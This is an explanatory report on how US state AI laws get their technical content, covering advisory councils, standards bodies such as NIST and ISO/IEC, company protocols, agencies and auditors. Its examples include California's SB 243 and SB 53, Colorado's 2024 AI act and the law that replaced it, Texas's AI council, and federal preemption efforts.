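# Who Writes the Standards When States and Cities Regulate AI

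## How a state AI law gets its technical content

In the United States, most law written specifically for artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI statute, but since 2024 legislatures in Utah, Colorado, California, Texas, Montana, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws. Some regulate chatbots, some regulate automated decisions about jobs or housing, and a few apply only to the companies that train the largest models. Legislators often write the central duty in general words, requiring a company to take "reasonable" measures, follow a "recognized" framework or keep a "protocol". Somebody other than the legislature usually supplies the technical content, which is the specific tests, thresholds, documents and procedures that the duty requires in practice.

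Subnational governments are all those below the national level, including American states, Canadian provinces, counties and cities. Cities also pass AI rules, such as New York City's rule on automated hiring tools. An American city generally has only the powers its state grants, so a state legislature can often override a city ordinance, and Congress, within its constitutional powers, can override both.

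### From statute to company procedure

A general duty can pass through five kinds of text before it changes what a company does.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It sets a duty, the penalty for violating it and the official who enforces it. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency writes under authority from a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comment. A standard is a document in which specialists set out specific requirements or methods, such as how to test a product. Most standards come from private organizations called standards bodies. A framework is a looser guide to finding and managing risks, and it usually has no pass mark. Most standards and frameworks are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A procedure is a company's own set of instructions for its engineers and managers.

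A New York bill, S 1169, would require companies that develop or use certain automated decision systems to have a risk management policy, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The policy would have to conform with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another standard that the state's Attorney General designates. Legislators would write the requirement, NIST staff would write the main standard, the Attorney General would decide which others qualify, and each company would write its own policy.

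Lawyers call it delegation when a legislature gives an agency or a private body the power to decide part of a law's content. S 1169 is unusual in naming an official to choose among standards. Fryc found that most comparable bills leave open who decides whether a standard qualifies.

### The open words in California's SB 243

Legislators can also skip the middle steps. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets an operator's chatbot engage with users only if the operator "maintains a protocol for preventing the production of" content about suicide or self-harm. It also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (thoughts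 of suicide).

The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The statute does not prescribe a method beyond that. One operator could scan messages for a list of phrases, while another could train a second model to score whole conversations for risk. The statute also doesn't specify how many missed cases are too many, whether the chatbot should end the conversation, or whether a person should review it. The chapter defines seven terms, but not "protocol" or "evidence-based".

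Elsewhere in the bill, the same legislators wrote a requirement exact enough for a programmer to implement from the statute alone. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

At first, the operator decides what counts as an adequate protocol, because it writes the document and needs nobody's approval. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they issued. The office must post the data, but the chapter gives it no power to reject a protocol and doesn't direct any agency to write rules. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under the chapter itself, a judge would therefore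 be the first public official able to rule on whether a protocol was adequate, and only after an injured person had sued.

Fryc explains that courts in negligence cases have long treated industry standards and customs as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If California judges reason the same way about SB 243, the protocols that most operators happen to adopt could become what the law requires of every operator.

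An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* analysis, required operators to undergo regular audits by an independent third party and publish a summary of the results. It also required them to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. The enacted text has no audit requirement, and the only number in the yearly report is the count of referral notices. The law still requires "evidence-based" measurement, but operators no longer have to report what they measure.

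SB 243 at least names a document that someone must write and publish. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used in development. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. In April the law firm Cooley (2026) found no clear pattern in the format or level of detail of these summaries, and no guidance from the state's Attorney General. Each developer therefore has to guess what its summary should contain.

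### Five routes

A state AI law gets its technical content by five main routes, which differ in who writes the text and who can change it once the law is in force.

| Route | Who writes | Who approves | Legal force | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | Appointed members, often from industry, universities and civil society | The council; then the legislature or agency, if it adopts the advice | None until a legislature or agency adopts it | The council can revise its advice; only the adopting government can change the law |
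| Standards body | Expert committees; for NIST's framework, federal staff with public input | The body itself, under its own procedure | None alone; a statute can make it a duty, a defense or a subject of disclosure | The body, whenever it issues a new edition |
| The company itself | The company's staff | Usually nobody outside the company | The company must keep or publish the document, and under some laws must follow it | The company, within any limits in the statute |
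| State agency | Agency staff | The agency, usually after public comment | A regulation binds; guidance usually does not | The agency, by a new rulemaking, or the legislature |
| Outside auditor | The auditor writes the findings; a statute, agency or standards body may supply the criteria | The auditor signs the report; some schemes also require the state to approve the auditor | The report can satisfy an audit duty or serve as evidence of compliance | Whoever wrote the criteria; the auditor, where the criteria are thin |

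Advisory councils have the least formal power, but their drafts can be influential. In Colorado, for example, a working group under the governor's office drafted a replacement for the state's 2024 AI act two months before the governor signed the act's repeal. Standards bodies may write with no particular state in mind, and a legislature can then attach legal consequences to their work. Texas legislators made compliance with NIST's framework, or another recognized one, an affirmative defense, so a company that proves compliance can escape liability. Standards bodies can issue new editions of such frameworks without a vote by the Texas legislature.

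The outside auditor's role is the hardest to classify. In principle, an auditor only checks a company against criteria someone else has written. But when those criteria are no more specific than "industry best practices", the auditor has to decide what the phrase means, and that decision becomes the law's technical content.

Legislators also combine the routes, most clearly in the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems). California requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for catastrophic risk, and to disclose whether and how far they have drawn on national and international standards. Company staff therefore write the binding document, and standards bodies influence it indirectly. Illinois also requires independent audits. California had enacted no such requirement by July 2026, according to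 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis, which concerns a bill for a state commission that would write standards for AI auditors.

### Why legislatures leave the method open

The usual explanation, which Fryc gives, is that states turn to outside frameworks because AI changes faster than legislation. Events since 2024 partly support this. Utah's legislature passed an AI disclosure law in March 2024 and narrowed it through two further bills in 2025. California's legislature postponed its rules on labeling AI-generated content from January to August 2026, before they took effect. If a statute specified a detailed technical method, the legislature would have to amend it each time engineers found a better one.

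The legislative calendar makes this worse in some states. The Texas and Montana legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and Texas limits its sessions to 140 days. Both states passed laws in 2025 that refer to outside risk frameworks, and neither has another regular session until January 2027. A threshold written into either law in spring 2025 would have stood for about 20 months unless the governor called a special session. Many state legislators also hold other jobs, and a small committee staff may have to cover AI along with every other technical subject on the agenda.

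Short sessions and thin staffing do not easily explain California's approach. Its legislature works full time and its committees employ specialist staff, yet it left the method open in SB 243. Fast technical change may be the reason, since a list of approved detection methods could have gone out of date before the first yearly reports came in. Open wording is also easier to agree on, because legislators who disagree about what a safe chatbot must do can still vote for a "protocol" and leave whoever writes it to settle the disagreement.

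### How far federal law has displaced state AI law

Under preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that preempts state AI laws as a class. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order does not itself repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 act, which the state replaced before any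 court ruled. In August 2026, the department sided with Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still listed a court ruling on either effort as something to watch for. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has been before House committees since July.

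That bill would change who writes the technical content for frontier models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and rules for licensing the organizations that verify them. States and their political subdivisions, which include cities, could impose no new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at laws like the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The bill would leave in place generally applicable law, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors and states' control over their own purchasing. SB 243 appears to fall outside the ban because it covers the operation of chatbots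 rather than catastrophic risk.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who sponsors the bill with California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed a softer version on November 19. Under this "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast asked who would judge which laws are more protective. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that the bill's prospects also depend on a new Congress, since Democrats are set to control both chambers from January.

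Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the federal equivalence clauses in the three state frontier AI laws. Each clause lets a designated state agency recognize a federal requirement that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal requirement instead, and it violates state law if it doesn't follow that requirement. In California and New York the clause covers only reports of serious safety incidents, while in Illinois it also covers the developer's framework and audits. Morrison Foerster's lawyers expect the clauses to make courts less likely to find the state laws impliedly preempted. Unless Congress expressly overrides these laws, state officials will decide which federal requirements can replace their own.

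## Advisory councils and working groups

A governor, legislature or agency can appoint an advisory body, but a legislator has to introduce its recommendations as a bill, which committees can then amend. How much of the recommended text survives depends largely on who appointed the body and whom its members represent. Legislators have less reason to rewrite the bill if the members include organizations that would otherwise lobby against it.

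### Colorado's open task force

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly in May 2024 and wanted changes before it took effect. A 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force worked on those changes. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Denver Democrat who had sponsored the act, chaired the task force, which included three other legislators, company representatives, academics and advocates.

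The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and posted its presentations, meeting summaries and draft recommendations online. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave presentations. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the disputed provisions by how likely agreement was and lists apparent consensus on only "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes". It makes no recommendation on whether companies should owe a duty of care, how much an AI system must affect a decision before the law covers it, or whether companies should get time to fix a violation before the state acts. Rodriguez's bill to amend the act died on the last day of the 2025 session. In a special session that August, legislators only moved the act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

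### The closed working group

Polis convened a new working group in October 2025 with a different design from the earlier task force. It had 19 voting members, two non-voting members and a professional facilitator, and it included no legislators or lobbyists, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025). Only five people from the task force returned. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed a similar format that August, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025).

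The Denver Post divided the members into AI developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. The Colorado Technology Association and Adam Burrows, co-founder of the venture capital firm Range Ventures, represented the industry. The Chamber, hospitals and school administrators represented organizations that use AI. The advocates included the ACLU of Colorado and the Community Economic Defense Project, an economic justice nonprofit. The ban on lobbyists did not exclude trade associations, whose presidents took part.

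The group met in private, and its business and technology members often disagreed with its civil rights and labor members, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reported that members told legislators they went through 11 drafts. Late disputes included whether to exempt hospitals and insurers altogether, and talks ran into the night before the release.

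On March 17, 2026, Polis announced a unanimous agreement, but Coltrain and Klamann (2026) reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every participant also voted for "targeted revisions", and each could have different revisions in mind. Burrows said he was one of the few to accept the text as it stood. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the yes votes came with "many caveats".

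### What the draft removed and what legislators changed

The 2024 act made companies work to prevent discrimination. Under the replacement, they mainly have to tell people about the technology. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists what disappeared:

- the duty of reasonable care;
- the annual impact assessments, in which a company examined a system's risks;
- the risk management program, and with it the clauses that rewarded companies for following NIST's framework;
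- every reference to algorithmic discrimination, which leaves the subject to older anti-discrimination statutes.

Companies also no longer have to report discrimination by their systems to the attorney general.

Under the new law, a business must give notice when it uses an automated tool that affects a decision about someone's job, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. If the decision goes against the person, the business has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must describe their tools' intended uses, training data and known limitations to the businesses that use them. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

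Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the draft as SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, with less than two weeks of the session left. The Senate voted 34 to 1 for it and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's lawyers judged that the legislature had adopted the proposal "nearly verbatim". The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), largely keeps the proposal's structure, but at least two terms became less favorable to business. The working group proposed giving companies 90 days to cure a violation, and the act gives them 60. The proposal also did not regulate contracts between developers and their customers, whereas the act voids contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other.

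Groups represented on Colorado's working group got provisions that suit them. Schools can meet their duties through the procedures they already follow under federal student-records law. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they use AI in employment decisions. Roger Gose, who represented school administrators, said smaller districts lacked the staff to comply with the 2024 act, according to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). That is a fair practical complaint, and a group without school administrators might have missed it. Patients had no comparable representative of their own, although consumer groups could raise their interests.

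### The xAI lawsuit and the Justice Department

xAI sued in federal court in April 2026, arguing that the 2024 act violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. The Justice Department moved to intervene. Attorney General Phil Weiser then joined xAI in asking the court for a pause. The resulting order, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes, bars enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law from the same session.

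The suit came after the working group published its draft, so it cannot explain what the draft left out. It did make the old act a weaker alternative for legislators, because the state had agreed not to enforce that act for the time being. Members faced other pressure while they were still negotiating. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in February 2026 the data company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami, a decision that critics blamed partly on the act.

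In October, the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. As of November 20, the new law was still due to start on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

### Objections and the sponsor's reply

The compromise divided groups that had defended the 2024 act together. Consumer Reports, the ACLU of Colorado and the workers' rights group Towards Justice had all signed a briefing for legislators supporting the act, according to Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law*. At the Senate hearing on May 5, the ACLU, which had a seat in the working group, supported the replacement. Consumer Reports and Towards Justice asked for amendments, as did a local of the Communications Workers of America and the Boulder Area Labor Council.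 The hearing record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), also lists business groups that asked for amendments, including the Chamber and a credit-reporting trade association.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) to the loss of the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. It added that the act exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools and does not let individuals sue under it. The signed text confirms each point, although people can still sue under older anti-discrimination law, and the act makes clear that both developers and the businesses using their tools can be liable. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the bill but said Coloradans "deserve much stronger protection", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs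 legislation* (2026).

Rodriguez defended the bill to colleagues as a start, though he said he was "not happy with the end-all product". In March he had told the governor's office that his priority was for people to know about the decision and have a chance to correct it. The act includes both rights. On signing day he said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the 2024 law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

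His case is stronger than it looks from the list of deletions, because the 2024 act had never taken effect and its opponents had already won one delay. But those facts also gave the opponents their leverage, and a legislature willing to let the old act take effect in June could have asked for more.

### The question the working group passed on

The earlier task force had failed to agree on which systems the law should cover. The 2024 act applied to an AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The working group chose a new phrase, "materially influence". Under the act, a tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor in it and affects the outcome. An employer could still argue that a résumé score was one trivial factor among many.

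The legislature let the attorney general settle such cases by writing presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". It also required him to adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. It appropriated $46,190 for the work, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The dispute then resumed before Weiser, whose office revised its draft rules in October and held a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute. He asked the department to narrow its presumption about material influence and give businesses at least twelve months to comply. EPIC's counsel testified that many of the draft rules would let businesses keep avoiding responsibility. Term limits force both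 Weiser and Polis from office in January 2027, so their successors will take over rules that hardly anyone has yet had to follow.

### California: researchers in place of negotiators

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for principles and left the negotiating to the legislature. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models based on their cost and size, regardless of how risky their uses were.

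After vetoing the AI safety bill SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom of California turned to three people for an alternative: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with a team drawn mostly from universities and research institutes. Unions, consumer groups and trade associations had no seats. The leaders had views and interests of their own. Li, for example, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up, World Labs.

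The group published a draft in March 2025, took written comments and released its final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17. The report did not endorse any bill. Wiener was already working on SB 53, which then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency and incident-reporting requirements that followed the group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

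| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose safety practices, security and testing before release | Requires this of large frontier developers |
| Developers should disclose how they acquire data and what effects their models have in use | Largely leaves this out; AB 2013 separately requires a summary of training data |
| Outside researchers who test models in good faith should have legal protection | Leaves this out; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
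| Developers should report serious incidents to the government | Requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers should have protection | Protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks, but not contractors |
| Thresholds should combine computing power with other measures, and officials should be able to update them | Combines computing power with revenue; a state department recommends updates, but only the legislature can make them |

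The revenue test fits poorly with the advice of the group, whose members doubted that general measures of a company's size were a good way to decide whom to regulate, because a small company can train a capable model. Legislators still had a political reason to add it, since critics of SB 1047 had warned about the burden on start-ups.

The group's argument that disclosure works better when independent parties can verify it had the least influence on the final law. The July version of Wiener's bill included yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. A separate bill, SB 813, addressed who should verify AI systems. The provisions that remained in Wiener's bill mostly require companies to describe and report what they do. Some large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so that part of the law required little new from them.

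### Texas: a council that cannot make rules

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect on January 1, 2026, creates a seven-member advisory body, the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. The governor appoints three members, the lieutenant governor two and the speaker of the House two. Members must live in Texas and have expertise in a relevant field, such as AI systems, data security, ethics, public policy or risk management. The act reserves no seats for consumers, workers or the industry.

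The council can study how the state regulates AI, report to the legislature, recommend changes to state agencies and train officials. It reviews the state's regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test AI systems with some legal requirements suspended. It also looks for regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies. The council may not adopt rules, issue binding guidance or override a state agency.

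HB 149 gives the council no authority to settle the act's unclear terms. If a company claims the act's defense for following a recognized risk framework and the attorney general disputes that the framework qualifies, the council could publish an opinion, but a judge would be free to ignore it. The council's main audience is the legislature, which has held no regular session since the act took effect.

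### One draft in several states

Legislators also form advisory groups among themselves. Connecticut Senator James Maroney led the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which brought together lawmakers from most states. The Future of Privacy Forum, which receives funding from technology companies, among others, convened the group. The group had no power over any legislature, but it had influence through members who introduced bills with similar definitions and duties in their own states.

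Rodriguez took part, and his 2024 act closely resembled Maroney's SB 2 in Connecticut. Both bills distinguished companies that build AI systems (developers) from those that use them (deployers), and both required reasonable care against discrimination by "high-risk" systems. IAPP (2025), a privacy professionals' association, noted that Colorado succeeded where similar efforts in California and Connecticut had failed. Virginia's legislature passed a related bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, another participant, filed a broad bill of the same type, then replaced it with HB 149, which dropped most of the duties on private companies.

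A shared draft saves work for legislators with few staff and gives companies similar terms in different states. It also gives opponents a single text to attack, and industry could reuse arguments that had worked in another state. Of these bills, only Colorado's became law in its original form, and the state has since repealed it.

The Forum's influence extended beyond the multistate meetings. Tatiana Rice, who worked there, sat on Colorado's 2024 task force and briefed its members on the act. Other organizations have copied the format. Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* describes a task force of young legislators that plans to produce a policy memo and help colleagues in other states, but has no common bill.

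### Expertise, balance and the share enacted

| Body | Who sat on it | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado task force, 2024–25 | Legislators, companies, academics, advocates | None of the disputed changes |
| Colorado working group, 2025–26 | Businesses, public institutions, advocates | Nearly the whole draft |
| California working group, 2024–25 | Mostly academic researchers | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
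| Texas council, since 2026 | Seven political appointees with relevant expertise | Nothing yet |
| Multistate group | State legislators | One law, since repealed |

Legislators enacted part of the advice from California's group, which had the most technical knowledge. They enacted almost all of the draft from Colorado's working group, which had the widest balance of interests of the bodies that produced a text. Bargaining seems to have mattered more than expertise in getting proposals enacted. Members who had agreed to the Colorado draft had a reason to defend it at the Capitol, while nobody in California had promised to support the researchers' full list.

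Colorado's open task force deadlocked and its later, closed working group reached a deal, but secrecy wasn't the only difference between them. The task force reported a year before the act was due to start, so members who disliked a compromise could wait. The later group had about three months left, and the governor wanted to sign something. Closed meetings may have helped its members make concessions, but they also kept unions and consumer groups without seats from contesting the draft until it was public.

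Neither group wrote the detailed technical requirements. Colorado's members decided who must receive an explanation, but the attorney general has to decide what it must contain. California's researchers recommended that developers disclose their tests, which developers still choose themselves.

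## How NIST and ISO write AI frameworks

State legislators who want a ready-made technical text usually name one of two documents, neither of which was written in response to a state law. The first is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which federal employees at NIST wrote after taking public comments. The second is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its work with AI. Experts from many countries drafted it and national bodies voted on it before the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it jointly.

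### How NIST drafted its framework

Wiley Connect's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* notes that Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the 2021 defense authorization act. The act gave NIST two years to develop it and required it to be voluntary. NIST is a measurement and research agency within the Department of Commerce and has no power to penalize an AI company.

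NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the dates of each step in writing the framework. In July 2021 the agency published a request for information, a formal set of questions to the public. It held a workshop that October and published a concept paper in December. NIST then took written comments on two full drafts, and discussed the first at a workshop in March 2022 and the second at another that October. It released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, along with a Playbook of suggested actions.

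NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on its AI Risk Management Framework from more than 240 organizations. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, then-director Laurie Locascio said they came from private industry, academia, civil society and government. The totals do not show how much each group contributed. NIST staff read the comments and decided what to change, without an outside vote. They also posted the comments online, so outsiders can compare a company's requests with the next draft.

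### Four functions and no pass mark

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, such as safety, privacy and fairness. It also sets out a "Core" of four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most subcategories describe, in a sentence or two, something an organization should have in place.

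| Function | What the organization does | Example: an employer whose software ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and lines of responsibility for AI risk | Names the manager who can withdraw the software |
| Map | Describes a system's purpose, setting and possible harms, and decides how much risk to accept | Records that the software could disadvantage older applicants |
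| Measure | Chooses tests, runs them and records the results | Compares selection rates by age and sex |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, decides whether to go ahead and responds to problems | Keeps, changes or drops the software |

Measure 2.11, the subcategory on bias, shows how little the Core specifies. Its outcome is that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". If the employer's software advances 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women, the employer achieves this outcome by comparing the two rates and recording them. NIST gives no ratio at which the difference becomes too large. A threshold already existed in the guidelines on employee selection that federal agencies adopted in 1978, which generally treated a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in this example is two-thirds of the men's, which is below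 that threshold.

The employer still has to decide under the Manage function whether to keep using the software. It bases that decision on its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear, which it set for itself under the Map function. The Playbook doesn't supply that figure either. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on testing, suggests that the organization "define acceptable limits for system performance".

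NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that experts had not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk. NIST also intended the framework for any sector and any use, and a single error limit could hardly suit both a music recommender and a cancer screening tool.

NIST tells organizations to follow existing regulations on acceptable risk and, where no guidelines exist, to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. This creates a problem for a legislature that wants NIST to explain the word "reasonable". If a state requires reasonable care and refers companies to NIST for its meaning, NIST refers them back to the law or to their own judgment.

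### The Generative AI Profile

A NIST "profile" adapts the framework to one technology or setting. In July 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. President Biden had asked for such a document in an executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the profile on its website. *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST's main page on the subject, describes the profile's purpose as helping organizations identify the risks of generative AI and choose actions that fit their goals.

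The profile covers twelve risks, including confabulation (false statements that a model presents with confidence), easier access to information about weapons, leaks of personal data, and damage to what NIST calls information integrity. NIST attaches more than 200 suggested actions to the subcategories of the Core. Under Measure 2.11, it suggests applying benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) such as the Bias Benchmark Questions.

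In the 2023 framework, NIST told developers only to evaluate their models, while the profile specifies which kind of test to run. But NIST does not set a score that a model must reach on the benchmark, so two developers could run the same test, get very different results and both have followed the profile's suggestions.

### How ISO and IEC produce a standard

ISO and IEC are private organizations whose members are national bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, is the United States member of ISO. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of the joint ISO and IEC technical committee has handled AI since 2017. It produced ISO/IEC 42001.

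A standard goes through several stages:

- National bodies vote on whether to start the project, and enough of them must offer experts.
- A working group of those experts writes and rewrites a working draft.
- The subcommittee circulates a committee draft to its member countries, which send comments. The experts revise it until the subcommittee's leaders find consensus.
- All national bodies can then vote on a draft international standard over twelve weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the subcommittee favor it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it.
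- If the vote leads to technical changes, the countries vote again on a final draft. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

Consensus here doesn't require unanimity, only that no important group with a stake in the standard keeps opposing it on a substantial issue. One determined group of countries or companies can therefore hold up a strict requirement for a long time, while few people will oppose a requirement to "establish a process". This may be one reason international standards are often worded in general terms. Another is that they have to suit organizations of every size.

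Each country works out its position in a national "mirror committee". The American committee for AI is part of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), sponsored by the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association. Companies, universities and government agencies can join the committee. Members must agree on one position because the United States, like every other participating country, has one vote in SC 42. A state that wanted to change a sentence in ISO/IEC 42001 would have to persuade the American committee, which would then have to persuade other countries.

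### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and sell copies, while NIST gives its framework away. The ISO/IEC standard is a management system standard, with the same structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security. An organization must define which of its activities the management system covers, make its leaders responsible for it, assess AI risks, assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society, check its own performance and correct failures.

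An annex lists 38 controls, or specific safeguards, in nine groups that include data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. One control calls for a process to assess the consequences of an AI system for individuals, groups and society. The organization compares the list with its own risks and records which controls it has adopted and its justification for leaving out any others. As with Measure 2.11, the organization must carry out the assessment, but ISO and IEC set no level of harm at which it must withdraw the system.

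The main practical difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework is certification. Private certification firms, rather than ISO, audit the organization and issue a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. NIST offers no certificate, so a company that says it follows the AI RMF can show its own records but no equivalent document from an accredited auditor. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system and only the activities the company chose to include. A company with a valid certificate can still sell a biased hiring tool, as long as it has the required procedures for finding and treating such risks.

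### Who sits on the committees

ISO publishes the list of countries that take part in SC 42, but it doesn't show who employs the experts. The most useful count of experts' employers comes from Europe. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write the standards that companies will use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its remit includes considering SC 42's texts for adoption, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. *Standardised bias?* describes one example, a 2024 specification on reducing unwanted bias in machine learning that JTC 21 based on an existing ISO document.

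Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, classified 143 people taking part in JTC 21:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and research | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, noted that companies and consultancies together made up 55%, and that US companies supplied almost a quarter of that group. Government officials would fall into the last row, so governments' share is at most a fifth.

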